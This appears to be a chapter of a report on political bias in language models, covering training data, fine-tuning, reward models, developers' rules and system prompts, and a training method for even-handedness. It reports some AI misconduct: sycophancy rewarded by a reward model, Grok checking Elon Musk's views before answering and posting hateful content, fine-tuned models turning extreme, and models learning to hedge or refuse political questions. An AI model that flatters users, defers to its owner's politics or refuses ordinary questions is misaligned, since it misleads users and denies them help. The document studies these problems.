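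For OLMo 3, one of the models, the data from later training stages is also public. It contained less political content than the earlier data but was more lopsided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one in the example answers and 4.46 to one in the pairs for preference tuning. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones in a test on news articles.

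To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues calculated a stance for each of eight policy issues:

S = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 60 documents support a larger welfare state and 20 oppose it, S is 0.5. The models' stances on the same issues were measured with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was 0.91 at the end of pre-training, 0.96 after fine-tuning on examples and 0.93 after preference tuning.

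These figures are imprecise because they rest on only eight issues. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.59 to 0.98 for the first and 0.80 to 0.99 for the second, so the rise could be due to chance. The pre-training datasets also resemble one another so closely (average correlation 0.96) that a model's stances would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. To show that the data causes the lean, researchers would have to change the data's political mix and retrain the model.

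Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If fine-tuning doubled the strength of all of a model's stances, the correlation would stay the same. The results suggest that the pattern of a model's views is largely in place after pre-training, but later stages could still strengthen its lean.

### Base models and assistants

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared 6 base models with 20 assistants on four measures:

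- whether their wording was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress
- the lean of their policy recommendations
- their sentiment toward 290 public figures
- their scores on three political questionnaires

On the combined score, every base model leaned less than the least biased assistant. The base models leaned mildly left on the first three measures and scored near the centre on the questionnaires.

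This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens the lean, but Rozado warns that base models are hard to measure because they often produce incoherent text. Suppose half of a base model's answers are coherent, with an average stance of −0.4, and the other half are gibberish that scores 0. Its measured stance would be −0.2. If fine-tuning made all the answers coherent without changing the average stance of the coherent ones, the measured stance would move to −0.4.

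Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested models repeatedly during fine-tuning to see when their stances changed. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two public datasets and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, almost entirely within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, barely changed the same model's neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

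Both copies learned to answer questions, so greater coherence cannot explain why they differ. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and the WildChat copy probably learned to do the same from GPT-3.5's answers.

Preference tuning usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers tend to take similar positions. The change also depended on the method. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 1 point with direct preference optimization, 20 points with a separate reward model and 27 points with a third method. Preference tuning could reshape the model's stances when the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly different values. This fits the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, in which simulated partisans rewarded their own side's answers.

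Models can acquire other traits at other stages of training. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Instruct acquired a preference for harmless options mainly during preference tuning. A related reasoning model went through the same stages but did not acquire this preference. Its preference tuning used comparisons of reasoning quality, whereas the Instruct model's used comparisons of chat responses. The behavior rewarded in training may therefore matter more than the training stage.

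### What reward models inherit

Pre-training can also influence preference tuning through the reward model, because developers usually build one by retraining an existing language model to produce scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading public reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

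Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work, the team compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human preferences. The Llama-based one scored forms of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based one scored forms of "Love" highest. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

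Christian and colleagues then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed during training but took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly disappear. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method preserved more of the original language model.

Pre-training can therefore affect the final chatbot twice, through the model's initial probabilities and through the reward. Suppose a model starts with a 60% chance of supporting a higher minimum wage and a 40% chance of opposing it, and the reward model has inherited a gap of 0.4 in favour of support. With a training strength of β = 1, the odds of support become

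(0.6 / 0.4) × e^0.4 ≈ 2.2

The chance of support rises from 60% to 69%, although human raters contributed nothing to the reward gap.

In this study, Llama-based models also gave higher scores to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Both groups therefore combine values that the left emphasises with values that conservatives emphasise.

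For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to help write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Three public reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then removed political content from the training data and trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. These models also favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

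The truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, so scientific consensus is a less likely explanation there than on climate change. They favoured right-leaning statements on taxes. Simple differences in wording did not explain most of the results, and Fulay and colleagues did not settle on a cause. Christian and colleagues' findings make pre-training a plausible source, although their study did not test political statements.

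### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, studied what they call ideological generalization, in which fine-tuning on one subject shifts a model's ideology on subjects absent from the training data. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stressed the economic costs of taxing capital, and the left-leaning one stressed how much capital the rich own. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and the instructions banned mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics.

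The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of 200 answers. They then asked about other subjects, and a grader model scored the responses from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift in category k is

Δ_k = average score of the fine-tuned copy − average score of the original model

Breadth is the range of categories in which this shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification compares fine-tuning with simply showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt:

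A_k = Δ_k after fine-tuning − Δ_k after prompting

| Questions about | Right-trained | Balanced | Left-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Average of ten such categories | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Hobbies, games and practical skills (control) | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

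The right-trained and left-trained copies shifted significantly in all ten categories, each toward the side of its training data. Answers to the control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

Amplification was much larger for right-leaning examples than for left-leaning ones. Across the ten categories, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the original model by about 0.15, most of the effect of fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples moved it by only about 0.01 on average, and on criminal justice they moved it slightly to the left. But on new economics questions, prompting reproduced most of the shift from fine-tuning in both directions.

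The results do not depend on the grader. Models from three other families, including different versions within a family, agreed with the original grader on the direction of at least 97% of the significant shifts. In a test of 159 forced-choice questions, which needed no grader, the original model picked the left-leaning option 70% of the time, compared with 42% for the right-trained copy and 86% for the left-trained one. These percentages average both orders of the options. Reversing the order changed the right-trained copy's usual choice on 40% of the questions.

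The balanced copy also moved to the right. Its economic score on the Political Compass rose from −8.38 to −3.50, slightly further than the right-trained copy's, which rose to −4.00. Part of the rightward shift may therefore come from training on academic economics in general, or from weakening a left lean that GPT-4.1 already had.

The same problem affects the replication on Gemma-3 12B. The left-trained copy moved by +0.087 and the right-trained copy by −0.039, but the balanced copy moved by −0.060. The Gemma results are good evidence that left-leaning answers spread to other subjects. They are weaker evidence that right-leaning answers do, though the right-trained copy moved further right than the balanced one in the forced-choice test.

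Graham and colleagues also report extreme answers, including claims that genes explain much of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people. On 85 prompts designed to elicit hard-right views, the right-trained copy's average extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The balanced copy also scored 0.28, so right-leaning economics alone cannot explain the increase. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training even if the new data has no political slant.

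### Personnel advice, music and sports teams

Few companies would train a chatbot on 200 essays about economic theory, so Graham and colleagues also tried more realistic material. Training on 62 right-leaning or left-leaning answers about business and finance produced an average shift of about 0.13 in the matching direction. Training on 50 answers in the voice of a human resources consultant, emphasizing diversity and systemic causes, moved the model 0.15 to the left. A company might want such a consultant without wanting the model's answers on crime or the environment to change.

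Fine-tuning on musical preferences produced some of the largest shifts. Training one copy of the model on 100 short answers expressing a preference for country music and traditional tastes moved its Political Compass scores from −8.38 to +3.38 on the economic axis and from −8.10 to +6.10 on the social axis. This took it from the libertarian left to the authoritarian right. The answers gave the model clues about the values of the person who might have written them. For example, one recommended songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

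Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used data with far fewer such clues. Every example consisted of the question "What's your favorite sports team?" and an answer that was only a team's name. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples naming teams from the American South, and another on 98 examples naming teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

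Terry registered nine questions in advance that asked the models to rate, from 0 to 9, their support for policies and parties or the seriousness of climate change. Contrary to the prediction, the two copies gave similar answers to most questions, with no clear lean to either side. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one.

The two copies' answers still differed from the original model's. The original almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while both copies occasionally gave it a 1. When Terry asked for reasons, the copies sometimes contradicted their own ratings or wrote nonsense. Terry suggests the copies may have learned to express opinions in general, or may simply have become less coherent.

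The format of the data may also explain the result. Each copy saw the same question nearly 100 times with a different answer each time, which trains a model to spread its probability over many answers. This could have made its political ratings more varied too. To test this, researchers could train a third copy on favourite ice-cream flavours in the same format. If its political answers also became erratic, the sports teams would not be the cause.

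### Why narrow training spreads

Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person might. It could have learned these associations in pre-training, because people who argue for lower taxes often argue for tougher sentencing too. This would explain why copies trained on opposite data move in opposite directions. It also fits the results for a copy trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music. That copy gave conservative answers about transgender people but leaned further left on the environment, and a music professor could plausibly hold both views.

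Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside four small models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of each model on each of six topics. They recorded which neurons, the individual units of the network, differed most in activity between the two copies. If Nᵢ is the set of these neurons for topic i, the "general political neurons" are those in all six sets:

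G = N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ … ∩ N₆

About 4.35% of the neurons in the models affected political answers across topics. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a version trained to lean right into the original model, its answers moved right on all the topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread between topics by an average of 20%, so most of the spread must happen in other ways. The training answers were openly political, and the same neurons might matter less for training data about music or hiring. An inferred persona could still explain the spread, because these neurons could be part of how the network represents one.

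Simple word associations may also contribute. When Graham and colleagues asked questions such as which way to turn at a fork, the original GPT-4.1 chose right 45% of the time, the right-trained copy 49% and the left-trained copy 36%. Political views have no bearing on such choices, so the training seems to have strengthened a link between the political and directional meanings of "left" and "right".

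Neither a persona nor word associations explain Terry's results well, because the Southern and coastal copies moved in similar ways. A general loss of restraint or coherence fits those results better, and might also explain why balanced economics made GPT-4.1's answers more extreme. But it cannot explain why left-leaning and right-leaning economics moved the model in opposite directions. Different kinds of data probably shift political answers through different mechanisms, and a single round of fine-tuning could involve more than one mechanism.

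### What a company should test

A company that fine-tunes a model to answer its staff's questions may not think to test the model's political answers, and the usual checks would not reveal a problem. All of Graham and colleagues' datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening, and the copies of GPT-4.1 trained on economics scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard mathematics test.

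Before training, the company can put five of its planned examples into the original model's prompt and ask questions about unrelated political topics. This test takes few resources, and any shift in the answers is a warning. However, it can miss problems, since the right-leaning economics examples would have looked almost harmless in it.

After training, the developer should put the same questions to the original and fine-tuned models. These should include contested questions, settled questions and mirrored requests on subjects that the training data did not cover, especially those users are likely to raise. Judging by the variation in results from the Gemma copy trained on right-leaning data, 100 questions would measure an average shift to within about 0.035 either way, which is enough to detect a shift of 0.1 but not one of 0.02.

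The company also needs a control copy, trained on neutral answers of the same length and style, to separate the effect of a slant from the effect of fine-tuning itself. It should repeat the training if it can afford to, because Graham and colleagues' confidence intervals reflect differences between questions, not between training runs.

If the tests reveal a shift, the company can add general-purpose data before trying a deliberate political correction. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of answers to ordinary requests, the average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.10 in the left-trained copy and to 0.02 in the right-trained copy. The left-trained copy was still significantly shifted in all ten categories, so the company would have to test again after adding the data. Testing could also save money for vendors to the US Department of Energy, who must pay to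 fix even accidental bias.

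## How developers train and instruct models on politics

Developers also change a model's political answers on purpose. They write rules for how it should behave, train it to follow them and add instructions before each conversation. Researchers have also recently tested a reward with an adjustable political lean, and training that rewards fair treatment of both left and right.

### The written rules

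The rules on politics in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), under the heading "Seek the truth together", depend on the kind of question. On factual questions, models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should describe laws, social norms and differing views without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so a model should say plainly that slavery is wrong.

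Under OpenAI's rules, models should also answer plainly when there is no serious case on the other side. One example is the question of whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war, to which OpenAI says the correct answer is "Yes". The Trump administration cited a similar incident in its order on "woke AI". Models may not refuse to discuss a subject because it is controversial, since OpenAI regards such a refusal as an agenda in itself.

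The rules still leave a lot to judgment. A model should present the strongest arguments for each significant view and give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence could conflict on the minimum wage, for example, if most voters supported an increase but economists were divided. Acceptance also depends on which country's voters are counted.

Objectivity is a default, and a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's models can override it, for example by instructing the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself. The same post states that only explicit instructions can override the default. CITP measured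 a small shift toward users' own parties when ChatGPT's memory was on, which is a fault by that standard because the users had not asked for it. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes settings that change how ChatGPT communicates facts without changing the facts.

Anthropic sets out its broadest rules for Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which mostly explains the reasons for Claude's intended behaviour instead of listing separate principles. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy, according to a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic can add guidelines on particular issues as long as they don't conflict with the constitution.

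Anthropic published more concrete political rules in November 2025. It wants Claude to use neutral terms, avoid unsolicited opinions and represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a position, Claude should usually give one that the position's supporters would recognise as their own.

### What a model should say about abortion

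Under OpenAI's rule for moral questions, the model should set out the main views without taking a stance when a user asks something like "What do you think about abortion?" In a similar example about affirmative action, one acceptable reply begins with the model saying it has no opinions. If a user insists that it pick a side, the model can jokingly flip an imaginary coin, and should remind the user that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's views.

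Anthropic names abortion rights in one of the character traits it has used in training. On such subjects, Claude should provide information or discuss different perspectives without expressing an opinion. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which Phan and colleagues reproduce, adds that Claude doesn't have to deny having opinions but can decline to share them, as a person might at work.

Google's public guidelines for Gemini also favour presenting several points of view on political subjects, and Meta says it wants its Llama models to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. xAI has been more willing to let its model take positions. In July 2025, it changed Grok's system prompt to tell the model to give its own reasoned perspective when users asked for one.

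The models don't always behave as these rules suggest. In Timoneda's experiment on abortion, GPT-5.5 usually took a position, despite OpenAI's rule, while Grok 4.3 rarely did. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly followed Anthropic's rule. The experiment used an API, so the consumer apps might behave differently. OpenAI also says that it writes its rules up to about three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour.

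### Character training

Anthropic uses what it calls character training to turn written rules into behaviour. It writes a set of traits in the first person, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them more closely. One trait is to answer so that nobody can identify the model as conservative or liberal.

Suppose a model is equally likely to say that abortion should be legal or to explain both positions, and that the second answer earns 2 points more for matching the traits. Under the idealised training formula that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with a training strength of β = 1, the chance of the second answer rises from 50% to

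1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 88%

The effect remains even if a business removes Anthropic's system prompt.

Traits can conflict. One commits the model to not generating rhetoric that could unduly alter political views or serve as political advertising. A persuasive speech on the minimum wage for a campaign volunteer comes close to that, yet under Anthropic's more recent list of ideal behaviours, Claude should write one if asked. Another trait discourages the model from pushing people to challenge their perspectives, which could make it less likely to correct a user's false belief. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

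The traits Anthropic trains Claude to have also reflect political choices. One is that the model should respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets this as bringing Claude into line with current political demands in the United States. Anthropic says it has trained models on traits like these since early 2024, before Trump returned to office, which weakens that interpretation. But it published the list only after the order on "woke AI", so political pressure may have influenced its decision to publish.

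### Instructions that take effect at once

Anthropic also steers Claude through its system prompt. In the Opus 4.7 version, Anthropic instructs Claude to treat a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make, not for Claude's own view. Claude should refuse only if the position is very extreme, such as support for targeted political violence. When it does make the case, it should end by presenting opposing views, even if it agrees with the position. It should also be wary of jokes based on stereotypes, including stereotypes of majority groups.

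In Phan and colleagues' tests, this prompt made Claude treat left and right more alike but made its answers less helpful. The average of the two scores barely changed, and the researchers conclude that prompting alone does not remove covert bias. Helpfulness fell partly because the prompt instructs Claude to include opposing views, while the helpfulness grader penalises long discussions of them in response to a one-sided request. Users who want to understand a debate might prefer the answers that the grader marked down.

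Changes to Grok's system prompt show that a few lines of instructions can greatly affect a model's political answers. In May 2025, Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. In early July, it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then removed the line within days, after Grok had posted hateful content. Later that month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering contested questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should match the company's position, and therefore told it to give its own perspective, independent of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok.

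Some changes in Grok's politics probably come from training rather than its prompt. Phan and colleagues tested successive versions through an API and scored how evenly they treated the two political sides. The scores fell from 47.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 37.4% for Grok 4.2 and 25.2% for Grok 4.3. The consumer product's instructions are an unlikely cause because the tests used the API. The scores do not show whether xAI intended the decline. OpenAI's scores have also varied without steady improvement: GPT-5 scored 42.6%, GPT-5.1 31.9% and GPT-5.5 38.0%.

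### A reward with a dial for political lean

A standard reward model gives an answer a single score, which does not show whether the score reflects accuracy, tone or politics. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) split the score into parts that a developer can inspect and change. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and used the 89 most relevant in their experiments. Two of the criteria measure how far an answer argues for liberal and for conservative positions.

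The researchers asked each model to rank sample answers in line with the constitution, then calculated how much weight each criterion needed to reproduce the rankings. They added an adjustable political term, giving a total reward of

R(y) = Σ_k w_k s_k(y) + (βσ/2) × [s_con(y) − s_lib(y)]

Here s_k is the score of answer y on criterion k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. The scores s_con and s_lib measure conservative and liberal argument. σ is the standard deviation of the unmodified rewards and scales the political term. Developers can raise or lower β.

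Suppose one answer supports a higher minimum wage and has an unmodified reward of 3.0, and another opposes it and has a reward of 2.8. If each scores 1 for argument on its own side and 0 for the other, and σ is 0.5, the rewards become

supporting answer: 3.0 − 0.25β
opposing answer: 2.8 + 0.25β

The supporting answer wins when β is below 0.4, and the opposing answer wins above that. The political term doesn't affect an answer that argues both sides equally or argues neither. Setting β to 0 doesn't guarantee neutrality, because any lean from the other criteria remains.

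Gaebler and colleagues applied different values of β to three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B). For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Raising β moved all three models to the right, including on topics that were not in the training data. The resulting range of political positions was about as wide as the range across existing models from various developers. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range, so changing β can create a political lean as well as correct one.

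Gaebler and colleagues found that changing the models' politics had few side effects on the other behaviours they measured. Harmfulness and scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed fairly stable, though some fine-tuned models scored below the originals. Increasing the reward for helpfulness moved some models to the left, especially Gemma when its reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. The researchers warn that training methods stronger than theirs, which only chose among existing answers, could exploit gaps in the criteria.

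Separate criteria can also reveal an unintended reward. For Gemma, the calculated weight on sycophancy was positive, although Anthropic's constitution discourages it. Gaebler and colleagues changed this weight to a penalty and asked the models to rate the same piece of writing for users who said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties made the ratings depend less on the user's opinion, including for types of text absent from training. A developer could use the same approach to make political answers more consistent across users, though this experiment used poems, mathematical solutions and arguments.

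Using a political weight, β, in training would also leave a record. The US procurement order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, and a large β would be strong evidence of intent. What counts as neutral would still be open to dispute. In this study, a grader model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like an answer better, so the political centre was the model's estimate of American opinion.

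### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues aim for fair treatment more directly. Their method, Political Consistency Training, rewards a model for describing political subjects in a balanced way and for giving real help with one-sided requests, whichever side they favour. These goals correspond to Sentiment Consistency and Helpfulness Consistency, the two scores from their test of covert bias.

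They took about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and used a language model to select roughly 500 with a clear left-right divide in Western politics. They built two sets of 500 prompts from these topics.

The helpfulness set contains requests such as "Tell me how good X is" and "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a position, policy, movement or figure on the left or right. The model should help with all of them. The sentiment set contains open requests, such as "Tell me about X", which do not ask for a particular side. Each open request has two reference answers, called anchors, one slanted subtly to the left and the other subtly to the right. The researchers produced the anchors by telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to act as a secret activist for each side while appearing neutral and avoiding false claims.

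Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers during training. For the helpfulness set, it gave each answer a score h from 0 to 5. A refusal scored 1, and an answer with specific evidence scored 4. To score 5, an answer also had to take a clear position, keep a measured tone and acknowledge strong counterarguments.

For the sentiment set, the judge compared each answer with the two anchors and gave it a score b from 1 (most left-leaning) to 5 (most right-leaning). A score of 3 marks the midpoint. The judge also gave a separate helpfulness score, h_aux, from 0 to 2. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

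r(y | x) = r_help(h) for a helpfulness prompt
r(y | x) = r_bias(b) × r_aux(h_aux) for a sentiment prompt

The function r_help converts scores of 0 to 5 into rewards of −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2, so only substantive answers, those scoring 4 or 5, earn a positive reward. For sentiment prompts, a balanced answer gets an r_bias of 4, a moderately slanted one 2 and a heavily slanted one 1. Broken text gets an r_aux of 0, an evasive answer 1 and a helpful answer 3.

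### Why the terms are multiplied

The next table compares the product with what the model would earn if the two terms were added.

| Answer to "Tell me about labour unions" | r_bias | r_aux | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Moderately slanted but helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Heavily slanted but helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
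| Balanced score but broken text | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With addition, an evasive answer would score the same as a helpful one with a moderate slant, and broken text the same as a helpful answer with a heavy slant. Multiplication removes both ties and makes balance add more points when the answer is helpful. Moving from heavily slanted to balanced adds 9 points to a helpful answer but only 3 to an evasive one.

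The product still leaves some incentive to be evasive. A balanced but evasive answer scores slightly higher than a heavily slanted but helpful one, 4 to 3, so a model that can't yet describe unions fairly might learn to say little about them. The other half of the training counters this by rewarding substantive answers on the same kinds of topics.

### The results

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The model's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its Helpfulness Consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than any frontier model's in the main comparison.

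The trained model also improved on forms of request that were not in its training prompts. On requests beginning "Argue that", its Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.2% to 60.5%. It leads on average, but Grok 4.1 Fast did better on those requests, at 71.0%, and on requests for a paragraph. The trained model was also still biased in many cases, since a score of 61.5% means that the grader found some bias in at least 38.5% of the pairs.

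The 50 test pairs probably share some subjects with the training topics, so tests with different questions are important. Phan and colleagues used three.

The model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness questions rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusal rate fell from 4% to zero. This test is the most relevant of the three because another team supplied both the requests and the scoring criteria.

The second test used the model's choices between outcomes affecting different groups to measure how many people in one group it treated as equal to a given number in another. Before training, its valuations of white people and of other racial groups typically differed by a factor of about 38. After training, the factor was about 3.3. The factor for political groups compared with moderates fell from about 28 to 4.8. Equal treatment would give a factor of 1, so large gaps remained. Few users ask chatbots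 to make such choices, but the change suggests that the training affected more than the wording of political answers.

The third test measured overt political lean from choices between 136 US policy proposals. On its scale, Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, though these positions are rough because another language model simulated the politicians' preferences. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0, the same position as Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was at −8.0 and Grok 4.3 at +3.0. The trained model was more moderate but still on the left, which fits the method's aim of making treatment fairer without setting a particular stance.

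### Why one goal is not enough

Phan and colleagues argue that training on either goal alone would teach the model a shortcut. If training rewarded only balance, a vague answer about labour unions would earn the same reward as a balanced answer full of evidence. The vague answer would also be safer, because any specific fact could tilt the description to one side, so the model would learn to hedge and refuse.

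Training only for helpfulness leads to the opposite problem. The judge would score an attack on socialism and an attack on capitalism separately, so both could get full marks for evidence and a clear position even if one blamed the whole idea and the other blamed a few bad governments. The reward would not discourage this difference.

Older models show that a model can do relatively well on one score and poorly on the other. Claude 3 Opus scored 48.6% for Sentiment Consistency, higher than any of the newer frontier models, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 31.1% for Sentiment Consistency but 82.9% for helpfulness. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports the argument but doesn't prove that each kind of training would produce the corresponding fault. Training separate copies of Qwen on each prompt set would test this directly.

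### Does the model learn fairness or the judge's taste?

A model trained to score well with a judge may learn what that judge tends to reward instead of becoming fairer. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by grading their main results with GPT-5.5 rather than Gemini, and they also repeated the grading with three other models.

| Grader | Sentiment Consistency before training | After training |
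|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (the training judge) | 17.4% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% | 45.2% |

The improvement was large under all four graders. It was slightly larger under GPT-5.5 than under Gemini, which would be unlikely if the model had mainly learned to write answers that Gemini scores highly. It was smaller under DeepSeek, which suggests that its size is uncertain.

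The training judge and the graders in this table all used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, so the model could have learned to avoid those techniques while still treating the two sides unequally in ways the list doesn't cover. The result on Anthropic's questions is better evidence against that possibility, because that test uses different criteria.

The midpoint is a harder problem. Suppose a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right) could measure slant exactly, and that Gemini's left-wing anchor on immigration is at −8 but its right-wing anchor is only at +4. The midpoint is then

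(−8 + 4) / 2 = −2

The judge would give the highest reward to an answer that leans slightly left and less to an answer at zero. Every grader that places the centre where Gemini does would score the training as successful.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model would inherit any such asymmetry as its definition of balance. They checked the anchors of four models before choosing Gemini's, and in 97.6% of Gemini's pairs the two anchors differed enough to use. But the check, which a language model carried out, didn't measure whether the two anchors were equally far from a fair answer. Phan and colleagues suggest trying anchors that people have written and labelled. Democrats and Republicans could also rate the existing anchors, which would show whether both sides see them as equally slanted.

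The midpoint between two anchors can be wrong even if the anchors are perfectly symmetrical. On climate change, a subtly right-wing anchor could avoid false claims but dwell on minor uncertainties, and the midpoint might do the same. Phan and colleagues say their method leaves consensus positions intact. They dropped purely scientific topics from the training set, which helps, but many policy topics also involve settled facts. For contested policies, they suggest that developers could replace the midpoint with the recommendations of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who study an issue and deliberate. The target would then come from public deliberation rather than the judge's idea of the middle, though it would still depend on which country's citizens took part.

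The training also used single requests with no information about the user, so it does not directly teach a model to give a conservative and a progressive the same answer. Phan and colleagues propose adapting the training to address sycophancy by using one anchor that flatters the user's opinion and another that contradicts it. Running Timoneda's scripted conversations before and after such training would show whether the answers still depended on the user's politics.

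## How contested questions are refused and hateful content is filtered

Developers also decide what their chatbots should never say. They mostly aim for fair answers to contested questions, but they try to block hateful content. A system that does not distinguish between the two will either refuse ordinary political questions or produce abuse.

### Contested, false, offensive, hateful and illegal

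The same subject can produce all five kinds of content, and each calls for a different response.

| Kind of content | Example about immigration | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Contested | "The country should admit fewer immigrants." | Explain the debate, or argue either side on request |
| False | "Most people in the United States were born abroad." | Correct it |
| Offensive | "Anyone who voted for that border bill is an idiot." | Depends on the setting, since a comedy sketch might include it |
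| Hateful | "Immigrants are vermin." | Don't endorse it, but quote or analyse it where there is a reason to |
| Illegal | A threat to burn down a particular family's home | Refuse to write it |

The categories overlap. Holocaust denial is false and hateful, and it is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. People can also express a contested position in hateful terms. If a user calls immigrants vermin and asks for a speech in favour of lower immigration, a chatbot can write the speech and leave out the insult.

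Many of the hard cases depend on context. A history teacher may ask which words segregationist politicians used in their speeches, and an accurate answer could include a slur. The answer would quote the slur without aiming it at anyone, but a filter that searches only for the word can't distinguish quotation from abuse.

Criticism of a religion is also difficult because it can overlap with attacks on the religion's followers. "The Catholic Church should ordain women" criticises a doctrine, while "Catholics can't be trusted in public office" attacks believers. "Catholicism makes people cruel" is about the religion but also insults its believers.

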